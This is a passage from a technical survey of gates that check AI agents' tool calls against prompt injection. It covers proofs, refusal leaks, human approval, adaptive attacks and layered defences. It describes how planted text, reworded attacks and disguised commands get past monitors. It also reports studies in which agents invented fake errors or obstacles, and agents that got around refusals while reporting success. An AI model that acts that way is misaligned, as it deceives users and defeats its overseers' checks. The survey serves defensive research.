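The separate model has no tools, so it can't add a payment, but planted text can make it quote private notes in an answer the agent was going to send anyway. The list of arguments can prevent such leaks but still allow unplanned actions. In Dongol's example, the agent may load only one approved web page, with no data attached, but an injected instruction can make it load that page when the plan doesn't call for it.

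The second row of the table, which Dongol calls a fence, comes with a general theorem. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, it has no injected instructions to obey, so it follows the plan. The first untrusted read revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. If the model later obeys such an instruction, the gate refuses the call and nothing changes, so the reference agent can match this step by doing nothing. The two runs therefore have the same *TE* list. This argument holds for any plan and any instructions the model obeys, as long as no later input gives the tools back.

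Like the strict FIDES rule, the fence blocks the legitimate £120 payment. A list of saved payees allows that payment. Dongol proves that the list gives relative robustness against injections that pay an account not on it. But the list does not stop a second payment to a saved payee, which is how the payments to the friend got through NOMOS.

Limiting each request to one payment would close this gap. In Dongol's invoice example, an agent that obeys any injection still has relative integrity if the gate lets only one effect through. With both this limit and the list of saved payees, an attacker could still choose which payee receives the payment, and the electricity bill might go unpaid. But the customer would lose at most one payment, within the usual limit on the amount, to someone they already know.

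### What the proofs assume

The plan has to exist before the agent reads anything untrusted, and trusted software has to carry it out. CaMeL works roughly this way, but in the ordinary agent loop the model chooses each call after reading the result of the last one. Dongol excludes such agents because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. This is a severe restriction, since most of the agents in the tests described so far use the ordinary loop.

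The fence theorem also assumes that each injected instruction leads to a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof does not cover a model that changes its behaviour in response to a refusal, or a tool whose answer depends on the agent's query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

Replies to the user do not count as effects in this model, so an agent can have relative integrity even if planted text makes it summarise a medical record falsely. It can also have relative integrity despite attacks that work equally well on the reference agent, such as a fraudster's account number in the bill's payee field. Complete mediation remains an assumption, so a proof of relative integrity would not have prevented the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

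### What this adds to a per-call theorem

A per-call theorem helps only against harms that someone anticipated when writing the rule. Whoever wrote the saved-payee rule did not think of a second payment to a friend, so the gate allowed it. Relative integrity rules out every sequence of actions that the plan could not have produced, including sequences that nobody thought to forbid.

It also makes other checks easier. Every run that an attacker can influence has the same *TE* list as some run of the reference agent, so any rule an engineer proves about the reference's lists, such as "never pay after a cancellation", also holds for those runs of the real agent. The reference is much easier to analyse than a language model under attack because it follows a fixed plan and never obeys planted text.

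The same method can deal with the fraudster's account number. Dongol recommends adding a check to the plan, such as one that allows payments only to the user's contacts, and verifying it on the reference. For the banking agent, the engineer would prove that the plan pays at most one saved payee per request, and relative integrity would extend that result to every run that a doctored bill can influence.

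## What happens after a gate refuses?

When a gate refuses a payment, the customer's money stays where it was, but the agent keeps running. The application normally puts the refusal into the conversation where the tool's result would have gone, and the model uses it to choose its next step. The model may correct the call, repeat it, give up, or tell the customer something untrue. If planted text is steering the agent, the attacker may also learn something from the refusal.

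### Explaining a refusal

*LEANGUARD* compared two kinds of refusal in its τ²-bench tests. A bare refusal showed the agent only that the call had not run. An explained refusal also listed the failed rules and included a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
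| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Refusals after which the agent repeated the call and failed again | 30% | 22% |

The rise in recovered actions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but most refused actions still never went through. About three quarters of the recoveries came in tasks the agent went on to solve, with either kind of refusal. Overall task success was two percentage points higher with explanations, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

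Many refusals leave nothing to recover. The researchers sorted the 1,613 calls that broke a policy rule by what would have fixed them:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

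The explanation for a refusal should state what is missing without suggesting another way to the same end. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that including recovery advice in a refusal leads some agents to get around the refusal and report success without mentioning it. Removing the advice and keeping a record of which effects the gate has refused largely prevents this.

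### Searching for a permitted call

When only the arguments are wrong, a program can search for a correction. LeanGuard's search tries up to 32 edits of the refused call, in order of preference. It returns the first edit for which Lean can prove that the gate would allow the new call and that the change meets conditions meant to protect the user's intent. Suppose 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget have been spent, and the agent asks to spend 70 more. If a smaller amount would still serve the task, the search can offer 40.

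The search found a provably admissible correction for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by argument values, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the order's original payment method (64) or paid for a flight change by card instead of a travel certificate (18). The researchers ran the search on recordings, so no agent received a correction. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call unaided, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The corrections were probably often right, though the agents in those 22 cases may also have been handling the rest of the task better.

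The proof does not show that the intent conditions are good, and for payments they would have to be strict. Suppose the planted line in the December bill asks for £600 to go to a friend on the saved list. The gate refuses because the limit is £500, and a search that is allowed to lower amounts then offers £500. A search that is allowed to change the payee could turn a refused payment to the attacker into a permitted payment to the customer's landlord. It would be safer to correct payments only towards values in the customer's own request or the bank's records.

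### What a refusal gives away

Explanations can also reveal protected facts. Suppose planted text gets an agent to request an employee's salary record, and the gate refuses. Answering "permission denied" rather than "no such record" reveals that the record exists, and the agent can pass this on in a later, harmless-looking message. *Causality Laundering* points out that tracking data from successful calls misses such a leak, because nothing from the record entered the conversation. The two-run definition of a conservative gate doesn't cover it either, since it concerns which actions the gate allows and not what its answers reveal.

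ARM, the gate in that paper, therefore keeps refused calls in its graph of past events. It draws an edge from each refused call to the next tool call, because nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the model. It then refuses any call that traces back to an earlier refusal through such an edge, either directly or through later events. In a hand-built scenario, ARM blocked a message that passed on what a refusal had revealed, while a simpler monitor let it through. Two further scenarios tested other features of the graph. None of the three used a language model, and the paper doesn't report how often ARM blocks legitimate calls.

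That rate could be very high because the published algorithm, read literally, refuses the first call after any refusal, records this as a new refusal, and so refuses the next call as well. None of LeanGuard's 48 recoveries could have happened under this rule, since each required at least one more call after a refusal. A workable version would probably apply the rule only to calls that send information out. According to the paper, linking neighbouring calls can block harmless ones and can miss leaks that surface several steps later.

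Controlling what the refusal contains seems more promising. "A new payee needs the customer's confirmation" reveals only the policy, whereas "this account has a fraud report" reveals a protected record. In the τ²-bench results, 1,017 of the 1,613 refusals (63%) called for a different tool, an earlier step or an approval, and a gate could usually explain those without disclosing any record. The gate can also use the same wording for nonexistent and off-limits records, and write the full reason to a log the agent can't read.

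*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tests a compromise of this kind with an agent that sells goods. After a rejected offer, the agent gets feedback that hides the buyer's price limit, and it may revise the offer once. A second rejection ends its turn. Limiting the attempts is sensible because even a refusal without feedback reveals a little about the hidden limit, and an agent could use enough refusals to narrow it down.

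The attacking model got none of its 29 unauthorised calls past ScopeGate, even though it received the gate's reasons for refusing. We would expect this from a gate that decides on trusted facts, because learning the reason does not change the facts. An LLM judge is more vulnerable, since its reasons can show an attacker what to reword. Refusing without explanation is therefore safer for an LLM judge, even if the agent recovers less often.

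### When the agent misreports the obstacle

An agent that can't do what the customer wants still has to reply. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agent could give out billing data only after the customer entered a one-time code. When a user threatened that the model's connection would "die" unless it gave up the information, the agent answered three messages in a row with what looked like a Python error. Once the user offered the code, it carried on as normal. The researchers report that no such errors had occurred anywhere in the system. The memory addresses in the messages fit that account, because they contain the letter "w", which is not a hexadecimal digit.

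The researchers then tried to produce such behaviour under controlled conditions. The agent's workflow blocked the step the customer asked for, a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and added instructions removed the agent's honest alternatives one by one. While the agent could still step out of its role or send the customer elsewhere, it fabricated no obstacles in 360 turns. It began to do so after the researchers removed the billing data and barred it from stepping out of its role. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off between two modules, neither of which its instructions mentioned. It fabricated obstacles in six of eight 60-turn sessions, on 1 to 30 turns in each of those six, and never before turn 11.

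In six further trials, the researchers put the correct billing figures into the conversation partway through. The agent used them when it had not yet fabricated anything, hedged after one fabricated turn, and ignored them in the four trials where it had fabricated at least twice. Each condition had one trial, so this pattern is only suggestive.

The instructions in these tests were extreme. Each level of pressure added to the ones before, so by the time fabrication appeared, the prompt already allowed plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse. At the highest levels it also forbade retractions and included fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. The imitation crash did not recur. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so their results show that a model can lie about an obstacle when its instructions leave no honest answer, but not how often deployed agents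 do so.

Of the five roles they tested, only the compliance officer did not fabricate at the level where the other four did, apparently because phrases like "I am not authorised to comment" suited its role. A payment agent should therefore have a similar sentence available. The application can also show the customer the refusal directly from the gate's log, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the model's account. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that someone who probes repeatedly can work out hidden rules from honest refusals, which is another reason to keep protected facts out of the wording of refusals.

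### Missions with no permitted route

Sometimes the agent can only truthfully report that the task can't be done. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. Some rules limit where aircraft and patient records may go, some specify what must have happened earlier, and some concern what a document's text says. A single violation can involve all three kinds of rule. An aircraft with the protective medical marking may cross the front line, but not with ammunition on board, and the ammunition might be mentioned only in the free text of the cargo list.

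A separate monitor checks each kind of rule, and the gate takes the most severe verdict. Like SiLR, the gate first tries every call on a copy of the simulated world. If a verdict is based only on a guess about what a text means, the monitor reports a presumed violation. The operator decides in advance whether the gate refuses such calls or passes them to a person.

Each monitor alone let seven of nine attacks succeed, and the best pair let three. All three together stopped every attack when the gate refused presumed violations, but let one through to a person when the gate didn't refuse them. The gate blocked none of nine legitimate runs. Because the researchers wrote the attacks against their own rules, the results show that the monitors complement each other but are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers probed the gate, they found three tools that could store a patient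 record without the location check, and an agent that could give itself the authority to release a record. They fixed both faults.

In a test of the effects of refusals, a scripted planner that did not know the rules on releasing records ran 400 missions. Without the gate, it delivered the patient's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the gate, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. The gate intervened in 308 missions. The planner recovered in 248 of them, using a median of two extra tool calls, and abandoned the other 60.

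In 79 of the 400 missions, no permitted facility was within reach. These included all 60 abandoned missions, so a correct gate had to let those 60 fail. The other 19 presumably involved records without protected details, to which the rules did not apply. The recoveries also relied on explained refusals. The planner used the explanation to choose its next step, trying another facility if the location was wrong and seeking authority if an approval was missing.

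The researchers also ran a small live experiment, in which Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, replaced the scripted planner and received each refusal so that it could replan. There were twelve episodes in each of four conditions:

| | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Calls refused per episode with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a planted instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
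| Without one | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

With a planted instruction, the 95% intervals for attack success are 25% to 75% without the gate and 0% to 24% with it. A gap of six against none would arise by chance in about one in seventy such experiments, so the gate almost certainly helped. A gap of one against none is no evidence either way. The gate refused nearly twice as many calls when nobody was attacking, which burdens legitimate work, although the model could replan after each refusal. Kekatos and colleagues caution that results for such a small model do not predict how often attacks on larger ones succeed. They also found no evidence that explaining refusals helped an attacker replan, but they had too few runs to rule it out.

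### From corrupted evidence to lost service

In the abandoned missions, the gate had identified the action as forbidden. A fail-closed gate also refuses when it cannot determine whether an action is allowed. In tests on DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Almost half were general shell commands, and 835 were orders to buy or sell shares without a stated price. Agents solved 149 finance tasks without the gate but not with it, and in 60 of these the gate's first intervention was a refusal of this kind.

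One refusal can also cause many more. In LeanGuard's medical tests, the gate refused patient registrations, so later steps referred to patients who did not exist. In all, the gate stopped 36,511 calls in legitimate medical tasks.

An attacker can cause such losses deliberately, either by putting garbage in a bill's amount field or by breaking the lookup of fraud records, which halts every payment that depends on it. If the gate instead allowed calls when evidence is missing, the same attack could let a theft through, so a bank should normally accept the lost service. The choice is much harder for an agent that orders a hospital's medicines. It also arises with LLM judges. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted text can overload a judge, which must then either let calls through unchecked or deny service to legitimate users.

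Failing closed does less harm if each refusal stops only the calls that need the damaged evidence. A broken fraud lookup should block payments but not balance enquiries, and the customer should have another way to pay an urgent bill. The gate should also rely as little as possible on evidence that strangers can write to, because they can spoil any field it requires from them.

### Asking a person

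Escalating to a person can rescue some of this work. The customer knows whether they hired a plumber, even if the bank's records don't show it. But the person has to read the question properly, and good evidence suggests that people often don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers rejected six of the 116 it missed.

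Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people guarding their own money may be more careful. But other evidence is consistent with the figures. In the user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask for approval. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and the participants had approved 133 of them.

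Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and linked 31 to such prompts. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, users had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. A payment prompt can also leave out what the user needs to know. It may show the account number correctly, but the customer can't tell from eight digits whether the account is the plumber's.

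More escalation can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so a person who can read each of five requests is likely to approve a dangerous one when the number rises to three hundred. The argument rests on modelling rather than a study of reviewers, but Anthropic's experiment found the same decline. Attackers can also exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. An evaluation should therefore not count an attack as blocked when it has only led to a prompt for human approval.

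The point at which the gate hands the decision to a person also matters. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This lets a stuck agent continue, but people were the weaker checkers in Anthropic's own test, and they take over just when the agent keeps proposing actions that the classifier labels dangerous. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a more cautious arrangement. The agent gets a limited number of retries with feedback, after which the gate blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. This is preferable for payments because no payment goes through if the person doesn't respond.

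*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks, monitoring the quality of their approvals, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving. A bank can't rotate its customers, but it can ask for their approval less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual commands, which suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole task. For the December bill, the agent could ask once, showing every payee and amount it intends to pay, and wait until morning if the customer is asleep. The gate could refuse any other payment without asking the customer.

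## How well do gates, alone and in layers, hold against an adaptive attacker?

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from benchmarks with fixed attacks, written before the gate existed. Attackers who adapt to the defence can do far better. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences that make a model resist or detect malicious text. Adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them found attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues, who recount this result, point out that researchers have mostly tested action gates the way they first tested those twelve defences, against fixed attacks.

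### What the attacker can still vary

If a detector reads the December bill, an attacker can keep rewording the bill to try to change the detector's verdict. Rewording can't change the saved-payee gate's verdict on a given payment, because that gate doesn't read the bill.

Persistence also helps an attacker less against a deterministic gate, because the gate gives the same answer to the same call every time unless its evidence changes. Retrying clearly helped against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for coding environments, where attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and over 99%, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

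The attacker can still vary which permitted action the agent proposes, and how often. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of this with two small models behind a deterministic gate. Of 156 attacks on each model, 2 succeeded with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12 with the 7-billion-parameter one. All 14 successful attacks aimed to falsify content in a way that the policy did not rule out, and the larger model complied more often. The gate determined which attacks could succeed, but not how often they did, so a better-written attack could push the success rate for that aim much higher.

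A proof like the one in *LEANGUARD* also covers calls that an attacker finds only after a long search, so the attacker has to exploit an assumption in the proof or something the policy allows.

Being deterministic isn't enough, though. *Governed Individuation* (2026) describes tests of four deterministic monitors against an attacker who disguises which file an action will touch, in eight ways of increasing subtlety:

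| What the monitor checks | Disguises that got through |
|---|---|
| The name or stated purpose of the action | 6 of 8 |
| Forbidden words in the command | 4 of 8 |
| The file that the command refers to | 2 of 8 |
| The file that the program actually opens | 0 of 8 |

The results were the same for all four kinds of forbidden effect tested, such as reading a secret. The first three monitors check a description that the attacker can influence, so they have the same weakness as a text detector. The last monitor checks the effect itself, and none of the eight disguises tested got past it. A new one might, but it would have to change what the monitor observes when the file opens, which is much harder than changing a name.

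Tether, the Lean-verified gate for command-line agents, also checks effects. Sistla and colleagues report that, on two sets of coding-agent runs, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, with false alarm rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. An adaptive attacker would start with the actions Tether can't trace, so the test described earlier, in which an attacking model began with a 40% success rate, is more informative here.

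A good design can also lose its value in a different setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tests versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to agents that run shell commands, using five models and 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither version produced a measurable security gain. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, and its CaMeL version kept only one part of the original design. Even so, the result suggests that a gate's published results may not hold for a home-made version of it.

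### Progent against an adapted attack

Narisetty and colleagues ran the most direct adaptive test of a published action gate. They tested Progent, in which a language model writes each task's rules and ordinary code enforces them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, served as both the agent and the rule writer. The researchers took the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every attacker goal for that application, and ran the whole study three times.

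The adapted attack on Progent targeted its rule-writing model, the only part that untrusted text can influence. The goal was to make the model widen the rules enough to allow the attacker's call.

| Application | Attack success, no gate | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
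| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

On average, the adapted attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest this may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. To look harmless to the rule-writing model, the planted text had to sound less like an order, which probably made the agent less likely to follow it. They used a single hand-written template and did not try an attack that optimises the text automatically or one that uses only actions the rules already permit.

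The 2.6% also understates the success rate of a sensible adaptive attacker, who would go back to the standard attack wherever it works better. Choosing the better of the two attacks for each application gives 3.7% in banking, 10.8% in Slack, and a mean of 4.8% across applications, which is still far below 25.8%.

Adapting the attack seemed to help only in banking, where the success rate rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. AgentDojo has nine attacker goals for banking, so this is a rise from 4 successes to 8 in 216 trials. The difference could easily be chance, but we would also expect a rise if the adapted attack sometimes worked on the rule-writing model.

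The office-work row doesn't measure security, because the agent ignored the planted text there even without a gate. Progent halved the number of completed tasks in that row and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger rule-writing model would probably do better, as the Progent paper reports utility close to the undefended level with GPT-4o. The paper also reports success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for its own adapted attacks on the rule-writing model, with every expansion of the rules approved automatically.

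A second test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It used a language model to rewrite the planted text repeatedly, guided only by how often each version succeeded. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place, but each round of feedback adapted the attack to it. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent. Against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%.

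Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the customer tells the agent to take its instructions from the content it reads, as in "do whatever the email asks". Such a request gives the gate little to derive its rules from, as in the bill-paying tasks where attacks got past Progent. An attacker who can't get past the rules may be able to wait for a customer to make a vague request.

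### Defences with a model in the loop

AttriGuard decides whether to allow a proposed call by testing what caused it. It runs the agent again on the same history, but with tool results that another model has rewritten to weaken any instructions in them. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same call, AttriGuard blocks the original. For the December bill, the agent should still propose the electricity payment, because the customer asked for it, but not the extra payment.

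He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, gave an automated attacker a description of the defence, the defence's reactions to each attempt, and 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. They ran the same attack on rival defences that detect injections, clean the text, or train the model to resist:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed → adapted attacks | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed → adapted attacks |
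|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0.0% → 82.0% | not tested |
| PIGuard | 4.9% → 52.5% | 0.0% → 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% → 29.5% | 0.0% → 41.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | 1.6% → 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 9.8% |

MELON and PromptArmor performed the same as AttriGuard in the fixed tests on Gemini. When the limit was raised to 500 attempts, the attack success rate against MELON rose to 90.2%, while the rate against AttriGuard stayed the same.

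AttriGuard's 6.6% is 4 cases out of 61, so the true rate for cases like these could be from about 2% to 16%. AttriGuard also ran at a stricter setting here than in its main utility tests, so those tests don't measure quite the same defence. In a separate comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting lowered benign utility by about three percentage points.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Looking something up is a plausible step in many tasks, so the attacker could drop the commanding language and merely mention the site. As in the content-falsification attack on the deterministic gate, the attacker succeeded by asking for something the defence had reason to consider legitimate. But AttriGuard's boundary depends on how two models behave, whereas a deterministic gate's is written down. He et al. state that AttriGuard is not provably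 robust.

SkillSonar did less well. It protects agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs, against skills that an attacker has tampered with. SkillSonar is itself a skill, with instructions for the agent to check each sensitive action and then go ahead, change the plan or ask the user. In the main test in *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which used fixed attacks, SkillSonar reduced the attack success rate from 48.2% to 10.4% for familiar kinds of attack. After an attacking model revised the malicious skills against the finished guard for three rounds, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 45.1% for attacks developed in the same way without SkillSonar.

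SkillSonar's effect varied widely by type of attack. It lowered the rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for skills that misrepresent what the task requires. Those skills are hard for SkillSonar to catch because it judges actions by whether they fit the user's task.

SkillSonar barely meets this report's definition of a gate. Nothing forces the agent to consult it or obey its answer, so it fails to provide complete mediation. When the agent could choose whether to load the guard, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of familiar cases and 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, only slightly better than with no guard. Three rounds of revision are also a modest effort for a determined attacker.

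*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model against an attacker that improves alongside it. The attacker keeps a library of strategies, and developers retrain the guard on the calls it got wrong. After ten rounds, attack success rates were 8.2% in familiar environments and 7.9% in new ones, compared with 14.8% and 13.2% for an agent that had only been told the policy. These figures don't measure robustness to an adaptive attacker. The attacker adapted during training, but the final tests used the same fixed calls for every guard, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody then tested the finished guard against an attacker that could adapt to it, which is the kind of test that MELON and PIGuard did poorly on.

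### Gates that have not faced the test

As of early December 2026, FORGE, LeanGuard and Agenra appear to have no published test against an attacker who adapts to them. In June, Narisetty and colleagues listed testing FORGE as future work. LeanGuard's attack figures come from DTap. Ma and colleagues say DTap has its own attacking agent, but that it targets the software running the agent under test, not added defences.

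The evidence on CaMeL comes mostly from fixed attacks. He and colleagues tried four kinds, and none succeeded, but CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed with Gemini when nobody attacked, from 57.6% to 38.0%. CaMeL's developers attacked their own system and found two side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through whether an error occurs, so an adaptive attacker would do better to target secrets before payments.

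ScopeGate has had only the small adaptive test described earlier, in which the attacker had no successes in 29 calls. If those calls were a fair sample of what such an attacker would try, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%.

There are good structural reasons to expect gates that decide on trusted facts to do better than the twelve broken defences. But the direct evidence is mainly two tests of Progent, both on weak agents, so the question is not yet settled.

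### How many layers is a stack worth?

Operators often combine several gates and allow a call only if every gate allows it. Two gates that each miss 10% of dangerous calls will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent, which the usual argument for combining gates assumes.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the assumption on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. The rule layer used 174 text patterns to detect risky commands, and the other layers were LLM judges. The table compares the rule layer paired with Claude Opus to Claude Opus paired with Claude Haiku.

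| | Rule layer and one judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions each missed alone | 75 and 59 | 59 and 59 |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Joint misses observed | 7 | 29 |

The rule layer caught 52 of the 59 actions that the first judge missed (88%), about the same share as it caught overall. The second judge caught 89% of dangerous actions overall but only 30 of those 59 (51%), so adding it to the first judge helps less than its overall rate suggests.

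Yang turns this into a single number, the stack's *multiplication-equivalent layers*. Suppose a stack consisted of *n* independent layers that each missed a share *g* of dangerous actions. It would miss a share *g*ⁿ in total. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *P* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers that miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, *g* = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

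For the rule layer and the judge, *p*₁ = 75/560 = 0.134 and *p*₂ = 59/560 = 0.105, so *g* = 0.119. The joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125, and

*n* = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.06.

For the two judges, *g* = 0.105 and *P* = 29/560 = 0.052, so

*n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.32.

The first pair is equivalent to about two independent layers (95% interval 1.72 to 2.48), and the second to about one and a third (1.16 to 1.49). If two equally accurate layers always missed the same actions, *n* would be exactly 1. The minimum is somewhat higher when the layers are unequal, so a value such as 1.5 can mean complete overlap if one layer is much weaker.

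The same pattern held for other combinations, and using a second judge from a different company barely helped. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, scored between 1.26 and 1.43. Yang notes that the study detected no link between the rule layer's mistakes and the judges', but did not show that they are independent. A planned statistical test for independence failed.

These counts treat an escalation to a person as a catch. This greatly affects the result for one judge, GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% if every escalation counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. The second figure is probably closer to what an operator would get, because Anthropic's testers rarely rejected dangerous commands.

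A layer's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through, so they did not improve the stack.

### An attacker who looks for the gap

The rule layer and the judge together missed seven of the dangerous actions in Yang's collection, or 1.25%. An attacker who picks actions at random from that collection would get through about once in eighty attempts, but one who finds any of the seven, and can use it for their purpose, gets through every time the gates give the same verdict on it. Similarly, the water tank's 1% risk became a certainty once an opponent controlled the inflow.

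Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the sets of dangerous actions that two layers miss. The stack misses the actions in *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂. Yang's measure estimates how much of a particular collection falls in that intersection, but an adaptive attacker needs only one useful action there. Adding a layer can shrink the intersection, but we can't tell whether it is empty, even from an *n* of 2 or 3. Yang states this limit and did not use an adaptive attacker in the study.

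Even without an adaptive attacker, the results changed with the test set. The rule layer missed 46 (53%) of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud services and software deployment, which the default rules were not written for. Each layer missed most of the 558 dangerous commands in another team's collection, and the rule layer's mistakes overlapped noticeably with the judges'. An attacker who knows the rules can choose actions they don't cover.

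Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards under adaptive attack. The stack protected Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot model from 2023, against requests for harmful content and did not check tool calls. One safeguard, which reads the model's internal activations, separated harmful from harmless requests well in ordinary data but blocked none of the adapted attacks. The strongest, a separate guard model, let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

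Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the whole stack at once and compared the results with a prediction based on testing each safeguard separately. The prediction overestimated security in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also underestimated how often the stack refused harmless requests, with a predicted rate of 60% and an actual rate of 83%. These percentages won't carry over to action gates, but the reasons for the mismatch do. Searching for an attack that beats the whole stack is different from searching for one that beats each safeguard separately, and earlier layers can change what later ones receive.

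Layering has a firmer justification when one of the layers is conservative. Let *A*₁(*T*, *u*) be the calls that a conservative gate allows, given trusted inputs *T* and untrusted text *u*, and let *A*₂(*T*, *u*) be the calls that an LLM judge allows. If both must agree, then for any doctored text *u* and clean text *u*₀,

*A*₁(*T*, *u*) ∩ *A*₂(*T*, *u*) ⊆ *A*₁(*T*, *u*) ⊆ *A*₁(*T*, *u*₀).

Even an attacker who completely fools the judge can't get approval for an action that the conservative gate would have refused with the clean text. The stack as a whole isn't conservative, because the doctored text may still cause the judge to approve a second payment to a saved payee. But the stack is at least as secure as the conservative gate alone.

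This bound disappears if the judge can overrule a refusal, because the stack then allows everything in *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂. An operator might allow this so the plumber's first bill goes through without a call to the customer, but an attacker who fools the judge can then have the money sent anywhere.

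## What should an evaluation of a gate test?

An attack success rate can be low because the gate refused the attacker's calls, because the agent never made them, or because the benchmark miscounted them. The six tests below distinguish these causes. Most of the methods come from published studies, but no gate described so far has been through all six tests.

| Test | Procedure | Pass condition | Failure it detects |
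|---|---|---|---|
| Gate alone | Submit forbidden and permitted calls straight to the gate | It refuses every forbidden call and allows every permitted one | A weak gate behind a cautious agent |
| Evidence faults | Remove, corrupt or delay each fact the policy reads | No call that needs the fact runs | Failing open |
| Paired runs | Change only the untrusted text | No refusal becomes an approval | Attacker's text serving as evidence |
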